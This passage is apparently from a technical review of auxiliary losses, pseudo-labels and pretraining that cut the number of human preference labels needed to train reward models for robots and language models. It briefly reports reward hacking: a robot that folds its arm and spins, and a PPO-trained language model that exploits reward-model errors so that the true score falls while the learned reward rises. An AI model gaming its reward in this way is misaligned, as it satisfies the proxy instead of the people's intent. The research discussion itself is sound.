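| True reward | 94 | 71% |

Without pseudo-labels, the reward model needs roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on the locomotion tasks, so VOTP reduces the number of labels needed there by a factor of about five to ten. Letting a reward model label its own training data can lower performance. On one dataset for a hopping robot, SURF's pseudo-labels reduced the score from 37 to 9. VOTP doesn't use the reward model to produce pseudo-labels, but if its video embedding doesn't capture something the person cares about, its pseudo-labels won't reflect it either.

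### Costs outside the label count

The methods need different things in place of labels:

| Method | Additional cost |
|---|---|
| REED | Training the encoder on the whole replay buffer at each pause |
| SURF | Training on extra unlabelled pairs, with a confidence threshold set for each task |
| RUNE | Very little, since PEBBLE already has three reward networks |
| Few-shot learning | Comparisons from ten related tasks |
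| Residual reward model | A hand-written reward, or 50 to 100 demonstrations |
| STAR | A second Q-function, and a softening strength that depends on the label budget |
| VOTP | A dataset of recorded behaviour, video of 10,000 to 50,000 pairs and a pretrained video network |

Few-shot learning can take more human time than it saves. Suppose people had to label the ten earlier tasks, each with as many labels as PEBBLE needs for one task. If each new task then needs a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE, the method saves labels overall only from the eleventh new task onwards. If the earlier tasks already have reward functions, these can generate the comparisons without human labels, which is how Hejna and Sadigh generated theirs.

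A prior is easy to write by hand when the task is to move an object from one place to another. It is harder to write one for a graceful walk, and people use preferences precisely for tasks like this, which have no obvious formula. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their most complete prior alone can earn a high true reward on most of their tasks.

REED needs no data beyond what the agent collects anyway, so it is most attractive for an unfamiliar task in a fast simulator. Someone who already has a large dataset of recorded behaviour has more reason to try VOTP, which took less than two hours per run.

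### Can the methods be combined?

Metcalf and colleagues write that REED, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net complement each other and can be combined, but their main results include no combination. Most of them could probably be implemented together, because REED trains the encoder, SURF adds training pairs and RUNE changes the agent's exploration. The label savings may not multiply, though, because SURF and REED both use unlabelled behaviour to make up for missing labels, so adding one to the other may help little.

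Other methods have been combined successfully. Cao and colleagues improved both SURF and Meta-Reward-Net by adding their residual model, testing each combination on two tasks. In STAR, softened labels alone add 88 points on cheetah-run, the cautious Q-function alone adds 118, and the two together add 222, slightly more than the sum. The softened labels act on the reward model and the Q-function acts on the policy, which may be why their gains don't overlap.

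RUNE looks like the most promising method to combine with REED. It sends the agent toward less familiar behaviour, which could add the variety that REED's replay buffer lacks on robot-arm tasks. However, REED's better encoder could also weaken RUNE. If the encoder leads the three reward networks to make the same predictions for states that no label covers, RUNE's bonus for visiting those states disappears, even if the predictions are wrong.

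SURF and STAR would conflict if combined unchanged. SURF accepts a pseudo-label only when the model gives it a probability above 99%, which requires a gap of 4.6 between the summed rewards. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, STAR trains the model towards a gap of 2.2 on the labelled pairs, so few unlabelled pairs would pass SURF's threshold. Lowering the threshold to 85%, for example, would let more of them through, but finding the right value would require new experiments.

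## What has been shown with real people and real robots?

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED only on simulated robots with simulated teachers. Verma and colleagues did the same with their own method in their first action-distance paper. These results don't show how many labels either method would save a person. The closest evidence comes from related methods. A real robot hand learned to turn a valve after a person had made ten choices between images, and robot arms have learned from a reward model trained on both step counts and comparisons. In other experiments, people had to supply the auxiliary labels, which helped somewhat but gave them more work.

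A simulated teacher differs from a person in ways that could change how many labels an auxiliary task saves. Its accuracy stays constant, whereas people tire, and ten thousand comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The mistake teacher errs on a random tenth of the questions, but a person's errors probably cluster on clips that are hard to see or compare. If those errors are all biased in the same direction, more labels won't average them out. People may also judge clips by something other than summed reward, such as regret.

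At least one of these differences could favor auxiliary tasks. If people judge actions by their outcomes, next-state prediction could save more labels with people than with simulated teachers.

### The distance to a chosen state as the reward

Hartikainen, Haarnoja and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, use step counts more directly than Verma and colleagues do. A person picks the state that looks closest to the goal. The reward for being in any state is minus the estimated number of steps from there to the picked state, rather than the output of a reward model trained on preferences.

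The estimate comes from a network $d(s, s')$ that takes two states and outputs a number. It trains on pairs of states from recent episodes, with $j \ge i$:

$$L_d = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \text{average of } \big(d(s_i, s_j) - (j - i)\big)^2$$

Because the network outputs the count itself and not a distance between two embeddings, its value can depend on the direction.

Training repeats a cycle in which the agent records an episode, the distance network trains on recent episodes, and soft actor-critic improves the policy for the current goal. Occasionally, the person picks a new goal from the final states of the latest episodes. In the corridor, a robot that has reached cell 8 would keep practising until it gets there reliably. Random variation in its actions would then sometimes take it to cell 9, which the person could pick next. The goal has to be a state the agent has already visited, because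 the distance network is unreliable elsewhere.

Recorded step counts don't reflect how often a route fails. Suppose one route to the goal takes two steps but works only one time in ten, and another takes three steps and always works. The first route's recorded count is still two, so an agent that only moved to reduce the distance would choose it. Hartikainen and colleagues instead train the policy to minimise the sum of the distances over the whole episode, so a failure that leaves the agent far from the goal adds a large penalty at every later step. They argue that this favours the safe route, but their argument assumes that every episode eventually reaches the goal. It therefore applies to failures that cause long delays but not to dead ends, for which the distance network has no recorded counts to learn from.

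### Ten choices and a valve

The robot was a hand with nine joints that had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. In the main experiment, its policy received only camera images of 32 by 32 pixels. Every 10,000 steps, an operator looked at 11 images and typed the number of the best one. Ten showed how the latest episodes had ended, and the other showed the current goal. The operator made ten choices in the first four hours.

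After eight hours, the robot hand performed about as well as one trained on a manually designed reward. It also matched VICE, which learns from example images of the finished task. VICE needed 20 of these images, and someone had to arrange the scene for them.

The paper counts this as ten preference labels, but each choice among 11 images implies ten pairwise preferences, so the operator supplied up to 100 labels in the sense used here. Looking over 11 still images is probably still much quicker than watching ten pairs of clips. The same correction applies to simulated locomotion tasks, where the method used 100 questions and Christiano and colleagues' method used 750. Each of the 100 was a choice among five states, which implies four pairwise preferences, so the saving shrinks from 7.5-fold to about twofold.

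Hartikainen and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached a better final result on every simulated task except the one with a hopping robot. But their method also used a more data-efficient algorithm to train the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step counts.

Tests on a simulated version of the valve come closer to doing so. Distances learned from recorded step counts worked with both numerical states and images. A reward of −1 for every step until the hand reached the goal worked only with numerical states. Q-learning, which builds each distance estimate on the estimate for the next state, worked with neither.

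This design needs few labels because they only have to identify the goal. In simulation, a variant with no labels learned to run and to balance a pole by always choosing the most distant visited state as its goal. But the person can express only a goal state, so they can't ask for a gentle turn of the valve over a violent one when both end in the same image. With a reward model, the person could compare clips of the two turns, and the model could still learn that preference with a step-count loss on its encoder.

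The goal image also contains details the person may not care about, such as where the fingers are. That probably did little harm here, because moving the fingers takes few steps compared with turning the valve. It could matter more in a cluttered scene, where the robot might spend many steps moving objects to match the goal image.

### Progress and comparisons in one reward model

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model jointly on a form of step count and on comparisons. (This is not the Liang who developed RUNE.) The model starts from a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters. It takes a written instruction and a video, and for each frame it outputs how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, which serves as the reward.

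The training loss has three equally weighted parts:

$$L = L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress loss trains one head to predict $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, so the halfway frame has a target of 0.5 regardless of the demonstration's length. The preference loss trains a second head to predict which of two videos, processed together, better fulfils the instruction. The success loss trains a third head to recognise frames in which the task is complete. All three heads share the language model's layers, so the preference comparison is an auxiliary task, while the progress head supplies the reward. These roles are reversed in Verma and colleagues' work.

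Waiting distorts these targets, just as it distorts raw step counts. If a human operator is slow to stop the recording, the progress target keeps rising after the task is done. Liang and colleagues therefore watched ten videos from each data source to find where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source. Several sources had erratic endings, so they used those only for comparisons.

The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. Nobody labelled new preferences for them. The program builds each comparison from existing data in one of three ways:

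- It pairs a more successful attempt with a less successful one at the same task.
- It pairs a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task.
- It pairs a clip of a successful attempt with a copy in which part of the motion runs backwards.

People still did much of the underlying work, because they had operated many of the robots and scored some of the attempts.

To test the losses, Liang and colleagues measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one.

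| Training | Unseen simulated tasks | New real-world recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress loss, successful attempts only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With the preference loss added | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts added as well | 0.92 | 0.64 |

So comparisons clearly help a model that learns from step counts. It remains open whether step counts help a model that learns from comparisons, which is what matters for saving preference labels. The ablations remove the preference loss, the success loss and each kind of comparison in turn, but never the progress loss. Removing it would leave the progress head, which produces the reward, untrained. A fair test would need a version that derives its reward from comparisons alone, for example through the Bradley-Terry formula. Liang and colleagues did replace their own preference loss with a Bradley-Terry loss, and the score on the real-world recordings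 fell to 0.33, but that version apparently kept the progress loss.

The Robometer paper then used the model's rewards to train real robot arms. In the online experiments, reinforcement learning adjusted a pretrained policy that initially succeeded in 20% of attempts. The paper compared Robometer with RoboReward, an earlier model that learned only to predict progress scores.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
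|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Each run took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes for the bowl task. The reward models also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward often gave the highest reward for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

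Each success rate comes from 20 trials. On the bowl task, the rates of 85% and 55% correspond to 17 and 11 successes, a difference of about two standard errors. The lead on the corn task is clearer. Neither result shows how much the outcome would vary if the whole training process were repeated.

It's also unclear from the robot results how much the comparisons contributed, because RoboReward was trained on less data, about 45,000 trajectories. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ranking score on the real-world recordings was 0.55, against 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Their only test of policies trained with and without the preference loss was in simulation, where the tasks were closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies learned these tasks fastest with the version of Robometer that used both comparisons and failed attempts.

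In all of these comparisons, the better video is the one that comes closer to completing the instruction, so a person who wants the bowl moved slowly would still have to supply labels. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a dataset of robot failures and corrections, not on one person's preferences, so it is unknown how many labels that person would need to supply.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

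A model trained on an auxiliary task without human labels keeps whatever information helps with that task, which may not be what a person cares about. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people show what they care about indirectly, by watching three trajectories of a robot arm and picking the two most alike. A person may judge two trajectories alike because both carry a mug high above the table, even if one swings left and the other right.

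If the person picks A and B over C, the encoder $\phi$, which embeds a whole trajectory, trains on

$$\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(A) - \phi(B)\|^2 - \|\phi(A) - \phi(C)\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

plus the same term with A and B exchanged, where $\alpha$ is a margin. Verma and colleagues' triplet loss has the same form, but here a person decides what is similar, so the loss doesn't have to assume that unlabelled behaviour is good. The two kinds of training happen one after the other. Once the encoder has learned from the similarity answers, it stays frozen, and new layers on top learn one person's reward from preference labels.

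Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated answers. Each trajectory of the simulated arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cared about only four features, such as the distance to a laptop. Reward models built on an encoder trained with 1,000 similarity answers predicted preferences better than those built on any other encoder in the test, including one trained on preferences from many simulated people. With 100 answers, the similarity encoder was of no use. Another encoder learned without human labels, by reconstructing its input. Reward models built on it predicted preferences poorly for the arm, no matter how many preference labels they were trained on. Reconstruction has to preserve all 2,037 numbers, most of which didn't matter to the simulated person.

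Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The arm was still simulated, and only its distances from the table and from a laptop mattered. The encoder trained on their similarity answers was about twice as good at predicting these two features as a random, untrained encoder. Reward models that used the trained encoder and learned from 70 of a person's preference labels also predicted the other 30 more accurately, although the advantage was much smaller than in the simulated tests. An encoder trained on the other nine people's similarity answers worked about as well, so a group can share the work of answering similarity questions.

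The study with people didn't include an encoder trained without human labels, so we can't tell whether training on step counts or next-state prediction would have worked as well. It also didn't measure how many preference labels the similarity answers replace. If they saved each person 50 labels, and both kinds of question took equally long to answer, 20 people would have to use the encoder to save as much time as its 1,000 similarity answers took.

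Reward models trained on 70 simulated preference labels were slightly more accurate than those trained on human labels, whichever encoder they used. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to noise in people's answers. But part of the gap may come from the test, because they scored the models trained on simulated labels against simulated answers. If a person gets 10% of the test questions wrong at random, even a perfect reward model scores only 90% against that person's answers.

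The statistical evidence for the similarity encoder's advantage was also stronger with simulated labels (p < 0.001) than with real ones (p = 0.025). An improved encoder can therefore look more reliable in an experiment with simulated teachers than it would be with people.

A random 10% error rate does not imitate the difficulties participants had. Some judged similarity differently when they changed the camera angle, and some struggled to weigh the two features against each other. The time they needed also varied from question to question. They were answering according to preferences the researchers had assigned, such as keeping the arm high above the table because of smoke in the kitchen. Labels for a person's own, vaguer wishes could be noisier still.

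### Rewards inferred from faces

People also react to a robot without being asked anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to infer rewards from such reactions. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi earn or lose money that the watchers would keep. The taxi gained 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The network was given no information about the taxi and predicted which of the three events had happened from the watcher's facial movements and head motion afterward.

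An auxiliary head on the same hidden layers predicts which of seven gestures, such as a smile, a frown or a nod, occur at each moment, and whether they look positive, negative or neutral. Cui and colleagues added this task to speed up learning and regularise the model on a small dataset.

The full model with the auxiliary task had the lowest average test loss. On new episodes with the same people, it ranked the three events significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024), as did the network without the auxiliary task (p = 0.0207). Each p-value compares one network with random guessing, so they don't establish that the auxiliary task improved the ranking.

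The auxiliary labels also took human effort. Two of the authors went through the videos and marked where every gesture began and ended. This work only has to be done once if the network then works for new people and tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether these labels replaced any preference labels.

Even people find faces hard to interpret. Six of the researchers tried to rank the events using the recordings, without being told what the objects meant, and only one did clearly better than chance. Smiles were common but didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events.

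In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards as it drove and earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. Fourteen of the original participants also watched a real robot arm sort cans from other objects. Averaged over all fourteen, the network's scores ranked the arm's eight trajectories fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the arm was only replaying movements the researchers had programmed and didn't learn from anyone's face.

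## Do auxiliary losses save labels for language-model reward models?

At least one auxiliary loss appears to save labels. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept training a reward model to generate text while it learned from preference labels. With 8,000 labels, the model predicted new preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model with 40,000. A contrastive loss has also raised accuracy, but only in tests with a fixed number of labels. Pretraining on website votes also makes a small set of labels more effective, although the votes are themselves human judgements.

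### What changes with a language model

For language models, a preference label compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear head that turns the final hidden state, the embedding at the answer's last token, into a score. A token is a word or part of one. The Bradley-Terry formula compares the two answers' scores directly, without summing over steps.

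The encoder in a language-model reward model learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text before training on preference labels begins. The models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), for example, were first trained on 400 billion tokens. A robot's reward model usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn how the robot's surroundings work from the auxiliary task. With a language model, an auxiliary loss is mainly meant to preserve what the encoder learned from text while training on the labels changes it.

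Next-state prediction would teach a language model almost nothing, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. Predicting which token the writer chose is the difficult part, so training on text is closer to imitating a policy than to predicting the results of its actions.

Li, Fan and Brantley (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show how much such an encoder can already contain. They froze a vision-language model and trained a linear head on one of its intermediate layers to score a web caption above an altered copy of the same caption. They used labelled data only to choose the layer. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this matched or beat GPT-4o. But even with a very good encoder, the comparisons still determine what the head rewards. Two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions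 tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

### Votes as cheap labels

Askell and colleagues added a training stage between ordinary text pretraining and the preference labels. In this *preference model pre-training*, the reward model learned from 8.3 million pairs that already existed online:

- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different scores, based mainly on votes
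- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism

They then fine-tuned the model on much smaller sets of comparisons, such as human rankings of article summaries. With 500 pairs, the extra stage significantly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. These results suggest that large models need fewer labels after the extra stage, but Askell and colleagues show the gains mostly as curves and don't say how many labels the stage replaces.

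Unlike a label-free auxiliary task, this relies on human labels. It needed no new labeling only because people had already cast the votes and reverted the edits for other reasons.

A detailed ranking learned from votes can also interfere with later training. The extra pretraining stage worked better when the model only had to mark the better text in each pair as good and the worse one as bad. This raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model pretrained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it later. They tested this with 676 artificial symbols in an arbitrary order. When the order in pretraining differed too much from the final one, the model learned more slowly than it did with no pretraining.

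The loss in the extra stage was the sum of the preference loss and a text loss, which trained the model to predict the better text of each pair. Askell and colleagues also tried each loss separately:

| Loss in the extra stage | Effect on later learning from labels |
|---|---|
| Text loss only | About the same as skipping the stage |
| Preference loss only | Helps with few labels, but eventually does worse than skipping the stage |
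| Both | Helps consistently |

The text loss alone presumably did nothing because the model had already had so much of that kind of training. The paper's explanation for the combined result is that the preference loss alone tends to teach the encoder trivial features, such as text length, and that the text loss makes it use more meaningful ones. All versions used both losses during the final fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text loss helps at that stage.

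### Generating text while learning preferences

Yang and colleagues tested exactly that. Their reward model, GRM, keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, and adds a reward head beside it. Both use the same hidden states. Training minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

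averaged over the labelled pairs. Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the text head gives to the preferred answer $y_c$ after the prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 with the standard two-layer reward head and 0.001 with a linear one.

Even with a weight of 0.01, the text loss contributes noticeably to the total, because the log-probability of an answer adds up over its tokens. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, then $\log \pi = -200$ and $L_{\text{text}} = 20$. The weighted text loss is 0.2, compared with about 0.69 for the preference loss of an untrained reward model. For answers this long, $L_{\text{text}}$ is almost exactly $\beta$ times the standard text loss, $-\log \pi$. Using the standard loss with a weight of 0.001 should therefore work about as well as using $L_{\text{text}}$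 with a weight of 0.01, and it did in their tests.

The text loss is added because the reward head starts with random weights. Early training adapts the encoder to this head, which can damage features from pretraining. The text loss counteracts this damage because the text head needs those features to predict tokens.

GRM trains on the preferred answers from the same pairs that supply the labels, so the labels determine which answers it learns to generate. Unlike REED, it uses no unlabelled behaviour, and any saving in labels has to come from learning more from each labelled pair.

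### Accuracy with 8,000 to 400,000 labels

Yang and colleagues trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested the reward models on 8,000 other pairs from this collection and on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, two datasets with different prompts and answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred answer higher. For the frozen version, they trained only a two-layer head and left the language model unchanged.

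| Labels | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
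| | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On Unified-Feedback, a reward model trained with the text loss on 8,000 labels scores slightly higher than the ordinary model trained on 40,000, so the text loss reduces the labels needed at least fivefold. With 40,000 labels, the text-loss model scores 71.5, which is 82% of the way from the ordinary model's score with 40,000 labels to its score with 400,000. To match that, the ordinary model would need about 260,000 labels if each doubling of the labels raises accuracy by the same amount, or about 330,000 if each additional label does, which is six to eight times as many.

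On the two other datasets, the model trained with the text loss on 40,000 labels beats the ordinary model trained on 400,000, a saving of more than tenfold. The saving is this large partly because ten times as many labels raise the ordinary model's accuracy by only two or three points. PEBBLE's curve was also nearly flat on quadruped-walk.

These estimates are rough because each accuracy, measured on 8,000 test pairs, has a standard error of about half a point, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. It also doesn't name the language model used for the 8,000-label experiment. The runs with more labels used a Gemma model with two billion parameters, and the scores from the 8,000-label experiment fit the trend in those runs.

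The gain on Unified-Feedback shrinks from 2.9 points with 8,000 labels to 1.1 with 400,000, as expected if the text loss helps most when labels are scarce. On the other two datasets, the gain is largest with 40,000 labels.

A reward model with a frozen encoder hardly improves with more labels, so the labels have to be used to train the encoder as well as the head. But training the encoder can also hurt performance. With 8,000 labels, the ordinary model, whose encoder is trained, scores 3.9 points higher than the frozen one on Unified-Feedback but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that training distorts the pretrained features, although the two models are practically tied on MT-Bench.

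### Does the text matter, or only the regularisation?

For robots, nobody seems to have compared next-state prediction with simply softening the labels. Yang and colleagues did make this comparison for their text loss, along with several others. These are the results with 40,000 labels:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
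| Softened labels | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Extra loss that raises the reward of preferred answers | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Text loss on unrelated text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Text loss on preferred answers | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

(The printed formula for softened labels only multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8, presumably because of a misprint.)

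Both text losses beat every other method on all three datasets, so the gain doesn't come from just any regularisation. The version that uses unrelated text is the closest to a label-free auxiliary task, because the text has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. That text came from web pages, books and scientific papers, and there was only as much of it as there was preference data. This version scored 70.8 on Unified-Feedback. The ordinary model would need about 160,000 to 260,000 labels to match that score, so unrelated text still cuts the labels needed by a factor of four to six.

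On HHH-Alignment, the unrelated text provides only half of the gain. The rest may come from training on the kind of answers the reward model scores, or from the labels used to choose which answers it learns to generate. Training the text head on both the preferred and the rejected answers would help separate these explanations.

Results are similar for a larger model, Mistral 7B, on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. With 40,000 labels, the ordinary reward model scored 68.2, and the version with the text loss and a linear head scored 78.3. The ordinary model reached 76.3 with 400,000 labels. About 60% of the ten-point gain at 40,000 labels comes from the reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Softened labels alone reached almost 80 on those tasks, so much of that improvement doesn't require a text loss.

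### Behaviour trained on these rewards

Accuracy on new preferences can be misleading, as it was for the robot that learned to fold up its arm and spin. Yang and colleagues therefore also used the reward models to choose responses and train language models. Here, a separate reward model supplied 20,000 labels and judged the results, much like a simulated teacher.

In one test, a language model wrote up to 405 answers per prompt and the learned reward model chose the best. With reward models based on Mistral 7B, the chosen answers had a true score of about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. In a second test, a language model was trained with PPO to maximize the learned reward. With the ordinary reward model, the true score soon fell while the learned reward kept rising, but with GRM both rose. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers on 100 prompts and preferred those trained with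 GRM in 68% of cases with the smaller reward model and 73% with the larger one.

The PPO runs omitted a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Without it, a policy can exploit errors in the reward more easily, so the difference might be smaller in normal use. All of these runs used 20,000 labels, so they show better behaviour from the same number of labels but don't measure how many labels the text loss saves.

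### Pulling partial answers towards good outcomes

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, use a contrastive loss that depends on what an unfinished answer leads to. For each labelled pair, the program picks two random positions in the preferred answer, $i$ and a later one $j$. It also picks a position $m$ in the preferred answer and a position $n$ in the rejected one. The loss is

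$$L_{\text{goal}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h_i, h_j)\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\cos(h_m, h'_n)\big)\Big)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are hidden states in the preferred and rejected answers. The first term pulls an early part of the good answer towards a later part, and the second pushes the good answer away from the bad one. Training minimises $L_{\text{pref}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{goal}}$.

If the first cosine is 0.8 and the second is −0.5, the loss is 0.37 + 0.47 = 0.84. The loss is 1.39 if all the hidden states are at right angles to each other and 1.63 if they are all identical, so it penalises collapse.

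Like the action-distance loss for robots, this loss compares two moments from the same trajectory. The action-distance loss trains a model to distinguish a gap of 8 steps from one of 80, while this loss treats every later position in the answer as an equally good match. But the hidden states contain information about which outcomes people prefer, which step counts don't provide.

That information comes from the preference labels, so the method can't use unlabelled answers. The encoder could also lower the loss just by recording which answer each token belongs to, because the first pair of positions always comes from one answer and the second pair from two different answers. The gains in accuracy suggest that it learned more than this.

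Nath and colleagues first tested the loss on 257,584 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect final answer. A program can check the answers, so no person judged these pairs. The loss made a reward model more likely to score a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. This probability rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that had supplied the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others.

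The reward model also judged unfinished solutions more accurately. This could help with a weakness of preference labels, which don't show which part of an answer made it good. But an unfinished answer can now get a high reward merely because it is likely to end well, even where a person might want to penalise the missing ending, as in a story.

The experiment with human preferences used the Helpful-Harmless dataset, with about 169,000 labelled pairs. The contrastive loss raised accuracy on new pairs from 68.2% to 70.5%. This gain is more than three standard errors on a test set of about 8,550 pairs, but Nath and colleagues list only one random seed, so it's unclear how much the gain would vary between training runs.

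Both experiments show higher accuracy with the same labels, but Nath and colleagues didn't train on smaller sets, so the results don't show that fewer labels would be enough. In the Unified-Feedback experiments, an ordinary reward model needed about five times as many labels to gain 2.3 points. The saving could be substantial if the same held for Helpful-Harmless, but the datasets and language models are different.

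### Joint training since 2025

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) also combines language and preference losses, in this case to train a reward model that judges edited images. It reports significantly better rankings than models trained only to score the images, without generating any extra text during use. This is a gain in accuracy and doesn't establish that the method needs fewer labels.

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that one version of its method, RR-Agree, matched the final RewardBench score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. However, it does this by learning how strong each preference is, which requires more information from people. The dataset has four human judgements for every pair, and the name RR-Agree suggests that it measures strength by how much they agree. If so, someone who normally collects one judgement per pair would need more judgements in total,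 even with 30% fewer pairs.
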